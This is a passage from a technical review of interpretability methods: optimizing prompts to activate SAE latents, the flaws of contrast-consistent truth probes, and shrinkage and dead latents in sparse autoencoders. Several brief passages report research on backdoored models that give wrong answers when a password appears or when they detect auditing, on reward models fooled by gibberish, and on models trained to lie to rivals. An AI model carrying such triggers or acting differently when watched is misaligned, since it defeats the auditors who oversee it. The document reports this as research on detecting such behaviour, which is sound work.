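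Thompson and colleagues also tried 50 random directions in each of seven layers, and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached higher values than the scan. When they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the natural text did slightly better, so EPO's advantage on these directions came from improbable text.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a search for prompts that have the same effect on a model as a given prompt. Adding a fluency penalty to the search produced prompts with fewer strange tokens, but their effect was less similar to the given prompt's.

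### Searches that stop too low

EPO's results also depend on the random starting point, a problem that fluency does not address. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron, each from a different start, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Most searches of this kind change one token at a time, so they stop improving when a better prompt would require two changes at once. For example, adding only one token of a two-token word may lower both fluency and activation.

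Cardoso and colleagues argue that this is the main difficulty with SAE latents. Some latents respond to only one token in the whole vocabulary, so the search may get little guidance until it tries that token. Their method, ADAPT, begins with a beam search that starts from thousands of single tokens, extends them with tokens the language model predicts, and repeatedly keeps the most activating sequences. ADAPT then improves the best sequences by swapping tokens, choosing at random between swaps guided by gradients and swaps drawn from the model's predictions. It keeps the prompts in three groups that mostly don't compete with one another, so that variants of one early success don't replace all the other prompts.

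The comparison covers 486 latents, 81 from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Cardoso and colleagues chose them to vary in how often they activate, how many different tokens they respond to, and whether they respond to single tokens or longer passages. They divided the activation for each optimized prompt by that of the strongest known natural example, so a ratio above 1 means that the prompt activated the latent more strongly than any known natural example. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 percent of the latents, than EPO on 78.6 percent, and than BEAST, a plain beam search, on 84.0 percent. GCG did better than BEAST in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, while ADAPT was more consistent.

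GCG also beat EPO on 63.2 percent of latents, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the fluency penalty. GCG improved six prompts independently, while EPO divided its six places among different values of λ and tended to fill them with variants of one prompt. EPO also ran for only 50 rounds, compared with 300 in the original work.

In a separate, more informative test, Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG at four strengths and ran it on 50 mostly difficult latents. Stronger penalties lowered activations across the whole set, whereas activations should have risen if the penalty kept the search away from dead ends. The starting point mattered more than the penalty. Starting from a prompt written by a language model led to higher activations than starting from random tokens in 62 percent of cases. Even runs from the same starting point typically reached activations that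 differed by 20 percent of the natural maximum.

### Whether fluent prompts explain more

A penalty that lowers activation could still be worthwhile if it made the prompts easier for people to understand. Three raters, including one of the researchers, judged prompts for 60 latents: the 50 mostly difficult ones and 10 more for which the search had beaten the natural maximum. For each latent, they saw a short explanation, natural examples, and one prompt each from GCG, GCG with a penalty (λ = 1) and ADAPT, in random order. They rated each prompt from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the examples).

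The penalty did not significantly change the ratings, while ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than those of the other two methods. Among the plain GCG prompts, those with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (r = 0.645), and prompts that exceeded the natural maximum were overwhelmingly interpretable. Prompts can be informative even when they are ungrammatical. For example, when ADAPT maximized a latent for Marvel films and one for magnets at the same time, its prompt contained the words "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark.

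Thompson and colleagues gave a different reason for the penalty, which was to exclude high-scoring gibberish. If the ratings are representative, high scores on SAE latents are seldom meaningless, and the usual failure is a prompt with a low score. Such a prompt is not a degenerate solution, because it does badly on the objective too. A fluency penalty can't fix it and may make the search harder.

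The raters already knew what each latent was supposed to detect, so the test shows that they could recognize a known pattern in a prompt, not discover an unknown one. The top rating also required a match with natural examples, which penalizes prompts that reveal a real but unexpected response. Adding 10 high-activation latents to a mostly difficult set widens the range of activations, which tends to increase a correlation.

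ADAPT adds a small fluency penalty late in the search, and it takes its starting prompts and many of its swaps from a language model's predictions. Knowledge of natural text may therefore be more useful for proposing candidates than for penalizing them.

Cardoso and colleagues suggest that fluency matters less here because the search targets a specific place inside the network, whereas an attack on a chat model can succeed in many ways. That can't be the whole explanation, since image searches also target specific neurons and still produce noise when unconstrained. The discreteness of text probably also helps, because a search over pixels can combine thousands of tiny adjustments, while a 10-token prompt leaves far less room for them.

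### Other targets and other tests

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) has 715 tasks, 205 of which ask for fluent text that activates an SAE latent. In a comparison on latents from Gemma 2 2B, EPO beat GCG on 92.4 percent, which seems at first to contradict the results above. But this figure counts only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which excludes more than half of GCG's output. EPO also worked on eight prompts at a time, while GCG worked on one. Even without the cross-entropy limit, EPO's prompts averaged 3.3 times the natural maximum and GCG's 2.2 times, so the number of prompts may matter as much as the fluency rule.

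The two studies agree that better exploration is needed. Graham and colleagues improved EPO by periodically freezing the most activating tokens and having a second language model rewrite the rest, which allows several tokens to change together. This version beat ordinary EPO on 60 percent of latents. The benchmark also supports using cross-entropy to measure fluency, since cross-entropy agreed closely with people's ratings of 80 sentences (a rank correlation of 0.94). But those people rated how natural the sentences were, not how well they explained a latent.

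Shortcuts were much more common when the target was the model's output. In one set of tasks, the search had to rewrite a sentence in a story so that a chosen word became a more likely continuation. In 8 of the 20 stories the researchers inspected, EPO inserted the chosen word itself. In another, the chosen word was "rash", describing a hasty health policy, but EPO wrote about shingles and fever. Thompson and colleagues had also seen the target word inserted, and banned it from their prompts.

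Output targets also did badly at finding hidden triggers. Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever a password appeared, then used EPO to search for text that produced wrong answers. It found one-word passwords in 5.1 percent of attempts and never found longer ones. Some of its prompts caused wrong answers by adding a different question first. In another model, the trigger was any sign that someone was auditing the system, and EPO again failed. When the researchers trained a probe to detect this trigger and used its direction as the target, the prompts came much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers nearly every time. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor would not normally have.

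However, optimizing for an internal target does not guarantee readable prompts. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) used EPO to find prompts that move activations away from traits such as sycophancy in three language models. Its objective divides the dot product by the activation's length, so the search cannot raise the score just by making the activation longer. The most effective prompts were still often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent. This may be because such a direction combines everything that differs between two sets of examples, so unrelated pieces of text can each contribute, whereas many SAE latents respond to something narrower.

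Starting the search from a phrase such as "Please answer honestly" gave more fluent prompts with little loss of effect. Without a penalty, a readable start may not keep the prompt fluent. When Akar began a GCG-style search from "Please answer in German", the text did not stay coherent and the success rate did not improve.

Text that maximizes a score learned from human preferences can also be meaningless. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training, can score gibberish above sensible reference answers.

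Another option is to have a language model write all the text, much as a generator network supplies all the images in some searches for vision models. The resulting text can be fluent without activating the latent strongly. In ContextBench, GPT-4o received a description of each latent and its strongest natural examples, but its prompts within the fluency limits averaged only 0.45 times the natural maximum. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to write explanations of latents. A second model writes sample texts for each explanation, and the explanation's score is the highest activation among them. For one latent related to the programming language Dart, a grammatical sentence reached an activation of 135.5, compared with a listed maximum of 80.6. Because only the best text counts, an explanation could score well by listing several strong triggers, even if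 they account for little of the latent's ordinary activity.

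## Truth probes trained without labels

Searching for an image or a prompt changes the network's input, but fitting a probe changes only the probe's weights, so every activation comes from text the network processed. Degenerate solutions still occur. The clearest case is training a probe to find what a language model treats as true without labels for which statements are true.

The labels for an ordinary truth probe come from people, who make mistakes, and some questions are too hard for anyone to label. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces the labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They argued that few other features in a language model would obey this rule.

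### The loss and the solution it blocks

For each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and records the model's activation at the end of each. The most obvious difference between the two activations is the last word itself. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each activation φ into a number between 0 and 1:

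p = σ(θ·φ + b)

Here θ is the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into that range. If p⁺ is the output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the output for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Training lowers the average loss over all questions. The first term of the loss penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two outputs, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to one. The second penalizes low confidence and is zero when either output is zero. The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and values on one side of 0.5 mean yes.

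Burns and colleagues foresaw that either term alone would allow a useless probe. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies the consistency term perfectly, since 0.5 − (1 − 0.5) = 0. The confidence term penalizes this probe by 0.5² = 0.25, while outputs of 1 and 0 receive no penalty. A probe that always outputs 0 also satisfies the confidence term perfectly, but the consistency term penalizes it by 1.

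The confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not near 1, so the best constant output is 0.4, with a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) correct this minor flaw with a symmetric version that treats 0 and 1 alike, and they also identify a much larger problem.

### Any yes/no property can reach zero loss

Let h be any yes/no property of a question, with the value 1 or 0. It could be whether the question mentions an animal. Now take the probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

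- consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
- confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. It therefore answers yes to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?" with the lowest possible loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove this in their first theorem. The proof works because the loss only compares the probe's outputs for the two versions of the same question.

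A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers imperfect probes. It states that for any probe and any set of yes/no answers, another probe gives those answers with exactly the same symmetric loss. The new probe replaces both of the original's outputs with one minus their value on every question where the answer should change. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7. In both pairs, the sum is 0.1 away from 1 and the output nearest to 0 or 1 is 0.2 away from it, so the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 either way.

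The theorems show that such probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. These questions depend on the model, the prompts and the optimizer, so they take experiments to settle.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on the language models Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points. In one task, one of the two texts called a movie review positive and the other called it negative. With ordinary prompts, the probes on Chinchilla recovered the review's sentiment well.

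The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The CCS probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent, which is chance, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. A probe trained with labels could still classify sentiment, so the activations still contained that information.

The added word can affect the probe even though both versions of a review end with it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a model may have a direction for a combination of two features. Suppose activations along one axis are +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. The mean is then zero for both the "positive" texts and the "negative" texts, so subtracting the means changes nothing. The "positive" and "negative"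 versions of a Banana review lie at +1 and −1, and those of a Shed review at −1 and +1. A probe along this axis can reach as low a loss as a truth probe, but its answers depend only on the added word.

A more realistic distraction was the opinion of a character, Alice. The prompt introduced her as an expert whom everyone copies, then included her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. Most probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. These probes may not represent her beliefs, however, since a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word for her opinion matched the last word of the text. The instruction-trained T5 showed a similar effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

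In another test on Chinchilla, the prompt showed Alice deliberately mislabeling texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it never gave her view of the text being classified. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the accurate ones only in their random starting weights.

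The distracting words "Banana" and "Shed" did not always mislead the probes. When the task was to identify a text's topic, the correct answer stood out more than these words in Chinchilla's activations, and the simpler unsupervised methods found it. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' explanation for all their results, that unsupervised probes tend to follow the most prominent property.

### Why the most prominent contrast wins

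Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. Applied to the differences φ⁺ − φ⁻, it gives a truth probe without a consistency or confidence term. Burns and colleagues found that it averaged 70.1 percent accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 71.2 percent for CCS. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) reports 73.1 percent for PCA and 71.1 percent for CCS. Even random directions averaged 64 percent there, which suggests that the paired texts matter more than the CCS loss.

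A short calculation by Laurito and colleagues shows why the two methods are so similar. For a given direction, let X and Y be its dot products with φ⁺ and φ⁻. Both have a mean of zero after normalization, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the dot products are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore optimizes for roughly the same properties as CCS, and both favor large contrasts.

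In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) measured what each term of the loss contributes. On five datasets where CCS works well, probes trained on the confidence term alone were 81 to 100 percent accurate, compared with 60 to 70 percent for those trained on the consistency term alone. Without the confidence term, the probes settled on directions in which the activations barely vary, where every output is close to 0.5. Fixing the length of the weights and removing directions with no variance did not restore the accuracy. The confidence term thus not only blocks one bad solution but also pulls the probe toward directions with high variance. This helps if truth is the largest contrast in the data and hurts otherwise.

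The confidence term also rewards larger weights. As in the two-axis example, doubling the weights changes no answers, but it lowers the loss from 0.072 to 0.014 if b is zero and the dot products are +1 and −1. Reading the outputs as probabilities is therefore risky. In one model that Fry and colleagues tested, a probe that looked very confident was right 52 percent of the time, while a much less confident probe on another part of the model was right 98 percent.

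### The case for the method

There is still substantial evidence that CCS often finds something close to truth. It was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers (after correcting for their bias toward particular words) and 83.7 percent for probes trained with labels. CCS probes trained on Amazon product reviews also averaged 71.8 percent on other datasets, which would be hard to explain if they had learned a quirk of the reviews.

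Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions answered incorrectly. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS stayed accurate at 83.8 percent. Starting with correct answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar prompt and not from the false answers. This weakens the evidence that CCS stays accurate when a model is misled.

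These accuracies also depend on labels, because the loss does not determine which side of 0.5 means yes. Burns and colleagues chose the side that gave the higher accuracy on the test data, though they also describe a way to choose without labels. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, still includes CCS for comparison and also uses labels to choose the side.

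Researchers mainly disagree about how many features behave like truth. Burns has argued that there may be only a few, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting text from the internet requires a model to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A coherent set of beliefs obeys the same logic whether or not it is true, so adding more logical rules to the loss would not rule these features out. That argument seems strong, although nobody has counted such features in a large model.

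### Repairs

The model computes the activations in these experiments from real input, so keeping the search close to natural data would not help. The problem is that unrelated solutions get the same score, so changing the method's bias only changes which one it finds. Probes fitted to labels by ordinary least squares have nearly the opposite bias, and *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that this bias pulls them into low-variance noise.

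Laurito and colleagues try to remove the distraction before training. Their method, cluster normalization, averages the two activations in each pair, groups the pairs whose averages are similar, and subtracts the means within each group. In the Banana and Shed example, the "positive" texts in the Banana group all lie at +1 on the misleading axis, so subtracting their mean leaves zero. The difference between true and false texts remains because the correct answer is "positive" for some reviews in each group and "negative" for others.

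When random words were added to the prompts for Mistral-7B, cluster normalization raised the accuracy of CCS from 53 to 77 percent and of PCA from 51 to 81 percent. A probe trained with labels reached 94 percent. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, CCS improved from 56 to 77 percent, but PCA improved only from 68 to 69 percent. The method can remove only distractions that are strong enough to form groups, and Laurito and colleagues say that it cannot separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. They also found the original distractions weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice.

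Other fixes change the loss. Fry and colleagues reward distance between the two activations in a pair and penalize the distance of their midpoint from zero. This reached 75.6 percent accuracy, but they used labels to choose how to weight the two terms. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), a loss that rewards the two activations for being mirror images made training more stable. The outputs of truth probes, including CCS, still shifted when irrelevant text came before a statement.

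Schouten and Bloem avoid random starting points by calculating a set of directions and ranking them by how strongly the paired texts contrast along each. This can reveal that a dataset contains more than one contrast. On COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second matched the correct answers 70 percent of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes. But a researcher still has to recognize what each direction tracks, and Schouten and Bloem used labels to confirm the second one.

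### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how changes to the data affected CCS, PCA and several other methods. When the prompt for a math problem mentioned a professor's answer, which was correct only at chance level, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Cluster normalization did not appreciably help in the professor test.

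The team also tested the methods on real political statements, with no added distraction. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from almost every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. A probe trained with labels on easier questions failed in the same way. These failures are hard to notice in practice, because people would use an unsupervised method when they have no labels to check it against.

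The opposite problem occurs when the desired property is not prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are consistent and predictable according to the model. In a test designed to be impossible, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study the wider problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, they show that correct human feedback during training can, under certain circumstances, give an AI system an incentive to answer honestly. But people may be unable to give correct feedback on the questions that motivated CCS.

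Labels do not guarantee a unique answer either. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained language models on a game in which they should tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. Jayabahu then fitted a truth probe to conversations with allies, where the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same. On conversations with rivals, the probe for one model ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards, scoring 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone seeing only this score might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth, although nobody had trained it against the probe.

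When Jayabahu fitted a probe to both kinds of conversation, where the two possible meanings of the labels differ, it scored 1.000 on the same test. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two meanings. The new data rule out the game's required answer as an explanation, but not every other property that matches the true bit. For example, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may just be detecting a copy of it.

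## Sparse autoencoders that shrink activations to lower their penalty

While the confidence term in CCS rewards a probe for larger weights, the usual penalty in an SAE rewards smaller activations, even when larger ones would describe the network better.

Researchers train SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents far more concepts than its activation vectors have dimensions. Each concept has its own direction in activation space, and only a few concepts are present in any one input. An SAE is meant to learn these directions without labels.

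### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation x into m numbers, one for each latent, where m is usually much larger than the number of entries in x:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Training sets the weights W and constants b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in f is the strength of one latent, and a latent is active when its strength is above zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's dictionary vector and adds up the results:

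x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b′

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight.

The researcher wants a low L0, the number of active latents. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves this count unchanged, so its gradient is almost always zero and can't guide training. The sum of the strengths has a useful gradient, and minimizing it pushes many strengths to exactly zero. But the sum also depends on how strong the active latents are. Shrinking two latents' strengths from 3 and 4 to 0.3 and 0.4 lowers the penalty from 7λ to 0.7λ without changing L0.

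### The scale loophole

Suppose the optimizer divides W and b by a number c and multiplies every dictionary vector by c. ReLU(z/c) equals ReLU(z)/c, so every strength falls by a factor of c, and each latent's contribution to the reconstruction becomes

(fᵢ/c)·(c·dᵢ) = fᵢdᵢ

The reconstruction and the active latents stay the same, but the penalty is c times smaller. With c = 1,000, a penalty of 7λ becomes 0.007λ. A larger c always lowers the loss further, so there is no best solution, just as the two-axis probe had no maximum without a limit on length. Once the penalty is close to zero, activating extra latents adds almost nothing to the loss, so the optimizer can activate many of them to reduce the reconstruction error.

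Researchers have known about this ambiguity since at least *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013), which recommends fixing the length of every dictionary vector at 1. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues do this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by rescaling the vectors after each training step.

The other standard fix is to weight each strength by the length of its dictionary vector, which makes the penalty λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖). Dividing fᵢ by c and multiplying dᵢ by c then leaves the penalty unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) credits this version to Tom Conerly and others.

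The two repairs have the same best solutions, because any SAE trained with the weighted penalty can have its vectors rescaled to length 1 without changing its loss. Training can still produce different results, because gradient descent follows a different path under each repair.

### The bias that remains

Closing the loophole stops the penalty from falling to zero for free, but the optimizer can still lower it by accepting a slightly worse reconstruction. Take a single latent whose dictionary vector has length 1 and whose true strength is 1. If the SAE gives it strength a, the loss is

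(1 − a)² + λa

The derivative of the loss is −2(1 − a) + λ, which is zero at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at a strength of 0.5, half the true value. The loss there is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 1 for a perfect reconstruction. One latent is active in both cases, so lowering the activation doesn't make the representation any sparser. Researchers call this effect shrinkage.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey, 2024) extends the calculation to a true strength of g. The best strength is then g − λ/2, or zero if g is below λ/2. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every latent, so weak ones lose a larger share of their strength. With λ = 0.2, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.9, a strength of 0.2 becomes 0.1, and a strength of 0.1 becomes zero.

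They also measured SAEs trained on the six layers of the language model Pythia-70m. In five layers, the reconstructions were on average only 84 to 89 percent as long as the original activations. Part of this gap would exist without shrinkage because, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, even an unbiased reconstruction is shorter than the original on average if it misses anything. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead calculated the single factor by which all of an SAE's reconstructions are too small. They found that standard SAEs were biased, and more so at higher values of λ.

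One way to correct the shrinkage is to train the SAE as usual, freeze the encoder so that the same latents stay active, and then adjust their strengths without a penalty. Wright and Sharkey did this by learning one scaling factor per latent and retraining the decoder, which reduced the reconstruction error by 9 percent. Replacing a model's activations with reconstructions makes the model worse at predicting text, and the correction removed 24 percent of that damage. As the calculation predicts, latents with weak activations needed the largest scaling factors. But frequently active latents also needed larger ones, which the single-latent example does not explain.

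### Choosing latents and measuring their strength

In a standard SAE, the same number determines whether a latent is active and how strongly. Four designs from 2024 separate the two in different ways.

For each latent, a gated SAE computes a gate, which turns the latent on if it is positive, and a separate number for the latent's strength. Both use the same encoder direction but different scales and constants. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it does not directly shrink the strength. Because an on/off switch has no useful gradient, a third term in the loss trains the gate by requiring its positive values to also reconstruct x. That term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the penalty cannot distort the dictionary.

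Gated SAEs needed only half as many active latents as standard SAEs for equally good reconstruction at many places in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also almost eliminated shrinkage. To test whether this explained the gain, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a standard SAE's directions and corrected only its activation strengths. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the improvement. The L1 penalty therefore seems to make the SAE learn worse directions too, which rescaling the strengths cannot fix.

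JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a threshold θ. The encoder's value passes through unchanged if it is above θ and becomes zero otherwise. Suppose a latent's value is 1 when a concept is present but can reach 0.3 when the concept is absent. A standard SAE can remove these false activations by subtracting 0.3 from every value, but this also reduces the true value to 0.7. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.3 removes them and leaves the true value at 1.

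The method also replaces the L1 penalty with λ times L0. For one latent of true strength g, the loss is λ if the latent is active at full strength and g² if it is off. The optimal activation is therefore g when g² is greater than λ and zero otherwise, so weak latents still disappear but the others do not shrink. Training is possible because the average loss over many activations changes smoothly as the threshold moves, even though the loss for each one jumps. The method estimates the slope of this average loss from values close to the threshold.

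In tests on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, *Jumping Ahead* found that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs at the same L0, and at least as well as TopK SAEs.

A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents for each activation, sets the rest to zero, and minimizes only the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. The researcher sets L0 directly, and training doesn't reward shrinking the latents' strengths. To check this, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in standard SAEs but did not consistently rise or fall in TopK SAEs.

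Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a small artificial network with known features. The strengths rose by 22.5 percent on average in the L1 SAE and changed by −0.05 percent in the TopK SAE. Reconstruction error fell by 91 and 65 percent, respectively. The TopK strengths were therefore also inaccurate, but not systematically too low.

Using exactly k latents for every token is wasteful when some tokens carry much less information than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the n × k highest activations across a batch of n tokens. Some tokens then used a single latent, and others used more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one token doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

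BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models tested, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU. But when the reconstructions replaced the activations in Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU harmed the model's predictions less at two of the three sparsity levels. A lower reconstruction error evidently does not guarantee that an SAE preserves the information the model uses.

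BatchTopK and JumpReLU both remain in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs. Decode Research's software guide, *Training SAEs*, says JumpReLU may be better but is harder to train.

The gains in interpretability are less clear. In a blind comparison, raters slightly preferred gated SAE latents to standard ones, but the difference was inconclusive (p = 0.060). Raters in the *Jumping Ahead* study found gated, JumpReLU and TopK latents about equally interpretable. Removing shrinkage makes activation strengths more accurate, but it doesn't ensure that the dictionary contains the right features. Whether it does also depends on the chosen L0.

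### Latents that stop firing

Some latents also stop activating altogether, and the new designs do not prevent this. If a latent's value before the ReLU is negative for every input, the ReLU always outputs zero and the latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. In a TopK SAE, the same happens to a latent that never ranks among the top k. The basic loss has no term that would reactivate such a latent.

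Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died in their tests. They also mention an SAE from Anthropic with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Dead latents waste computation, worsen reconstruction, and leave less room in the dictionary for rare concepts.

An early remedy was to restart dead latents at intervals with new weights. Gao and colleagues instead begin training with each latent's encoder weights parallel to its dictionary vector, and add an auxiliary loss:

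L_aux = ‖e − ê‖², where e = x − x̂

Here e is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and ê is a reconstruction of e from the dead latents with the highest encoder values, typically 512 of them. The full loss adds this term with a small weight, typically 1/32, which gives dead latents a gradient toward reconstructing what the active ones miss. The term adds about 10 percent to the computation. In an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, only 7 percent of latents were dead.

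The choice of variables may matter here too. In *Jumping Ahead*, gated SAEs needed periodic restarts with the original penalty and vectors of length 1, but not with the length-weighted penalty. JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents without restarts or an auxiliary loss.

The auxiliary loss does not always prevent dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that their number rose at an L0 of 15 in BatchTopK SAEs, and rose more in a variant that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. These latents still fired, but too rarely to count as alive. The paper attributes the increase to training settling into a poor local optimum.

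### Feature starvation

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that very similar dictionary vectors are a deeper cause of dead latents. If two vectors of length 1 point only one degree apart, moving x by about 0.017 can shift nearly all the strength from one latent to the other in the solution that minimizes the L1 loss. An encoder with one linear step and a ReLU can hardly follow such abrupt changes. They argue that training eventually pushes the unstable latents below zero, where they stay.

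Their remedy combines two older ideas from statistics, and its loss is

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁(w₁f₁ + … + wₘfₘ) + λ₂(f₁² + … + fₘ²)

The squared term favors splitting strength equally between similar latents. If two dictionary vectors are identical and their strengths must add up to 1, the L1 penalty is the same for every split, but the sum of squares is 1 if one latent has all the strength and 0.5 if they share it equally. The weights w, which address shrinkage, come from a running average of each latent's strength. They are small for latents that are usually strong and large for those that are usually weak. Because this weighting could kill latents that develop slowly, training begins with equal weights.

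Chaudhry and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights, when x changes, the best strengths change by at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times as much. They used λ₂ = 0.0001 on Llama 3.1 8B, which makes this factor about 35, so the guarantee still permits quite abrupt changes. It also applies only to the best strengths, not to those a trained encoder produces.

They compared the method with TopK SAEs on two language models. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, so higher is better.

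| Model | L0 (approximate) | Dead latents, TopK / new method | Explained variance, TopK / new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% / 6.6% | 0.680 / 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% / 1.3% | 0.760 / 0.719 |
| Pythia 70M | 128 | 12.0% / 3.1% | 0.904 / 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% / 55.4% | 0.505 / 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% / 45.0% | 0.580 / 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% / 39.3% | 0.656 / 0.469 |

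The new method always reconstructed the activations less well, though it left fewer latents dead in all but one case. On Llama at the lowest L0, it lost more than half of the explained variance. Some shrinkage also remained. On Pythia at an L0 of 128, the method scored 0.876 on the paper's measure of shrinkage, where higher is better, compared with 0.954 for TopK.

The comparison also makes TopK look worse than it is in normal use, because the team trained every SAE without an auxiliary loss. *Jumping Ahead* trained TopK SAEs of the same size, about 131,000 latents, with the auxiliary loss and on 8 billion tokens instead of 400 million. Those SAEs consistently had few dead latents. The comparison is inexact because the models differed, but it suggests that most of the 80 percent came from the training setup. The theory also doesn't directly explain why TopK latents die, since TopK has no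 L1 penalty.

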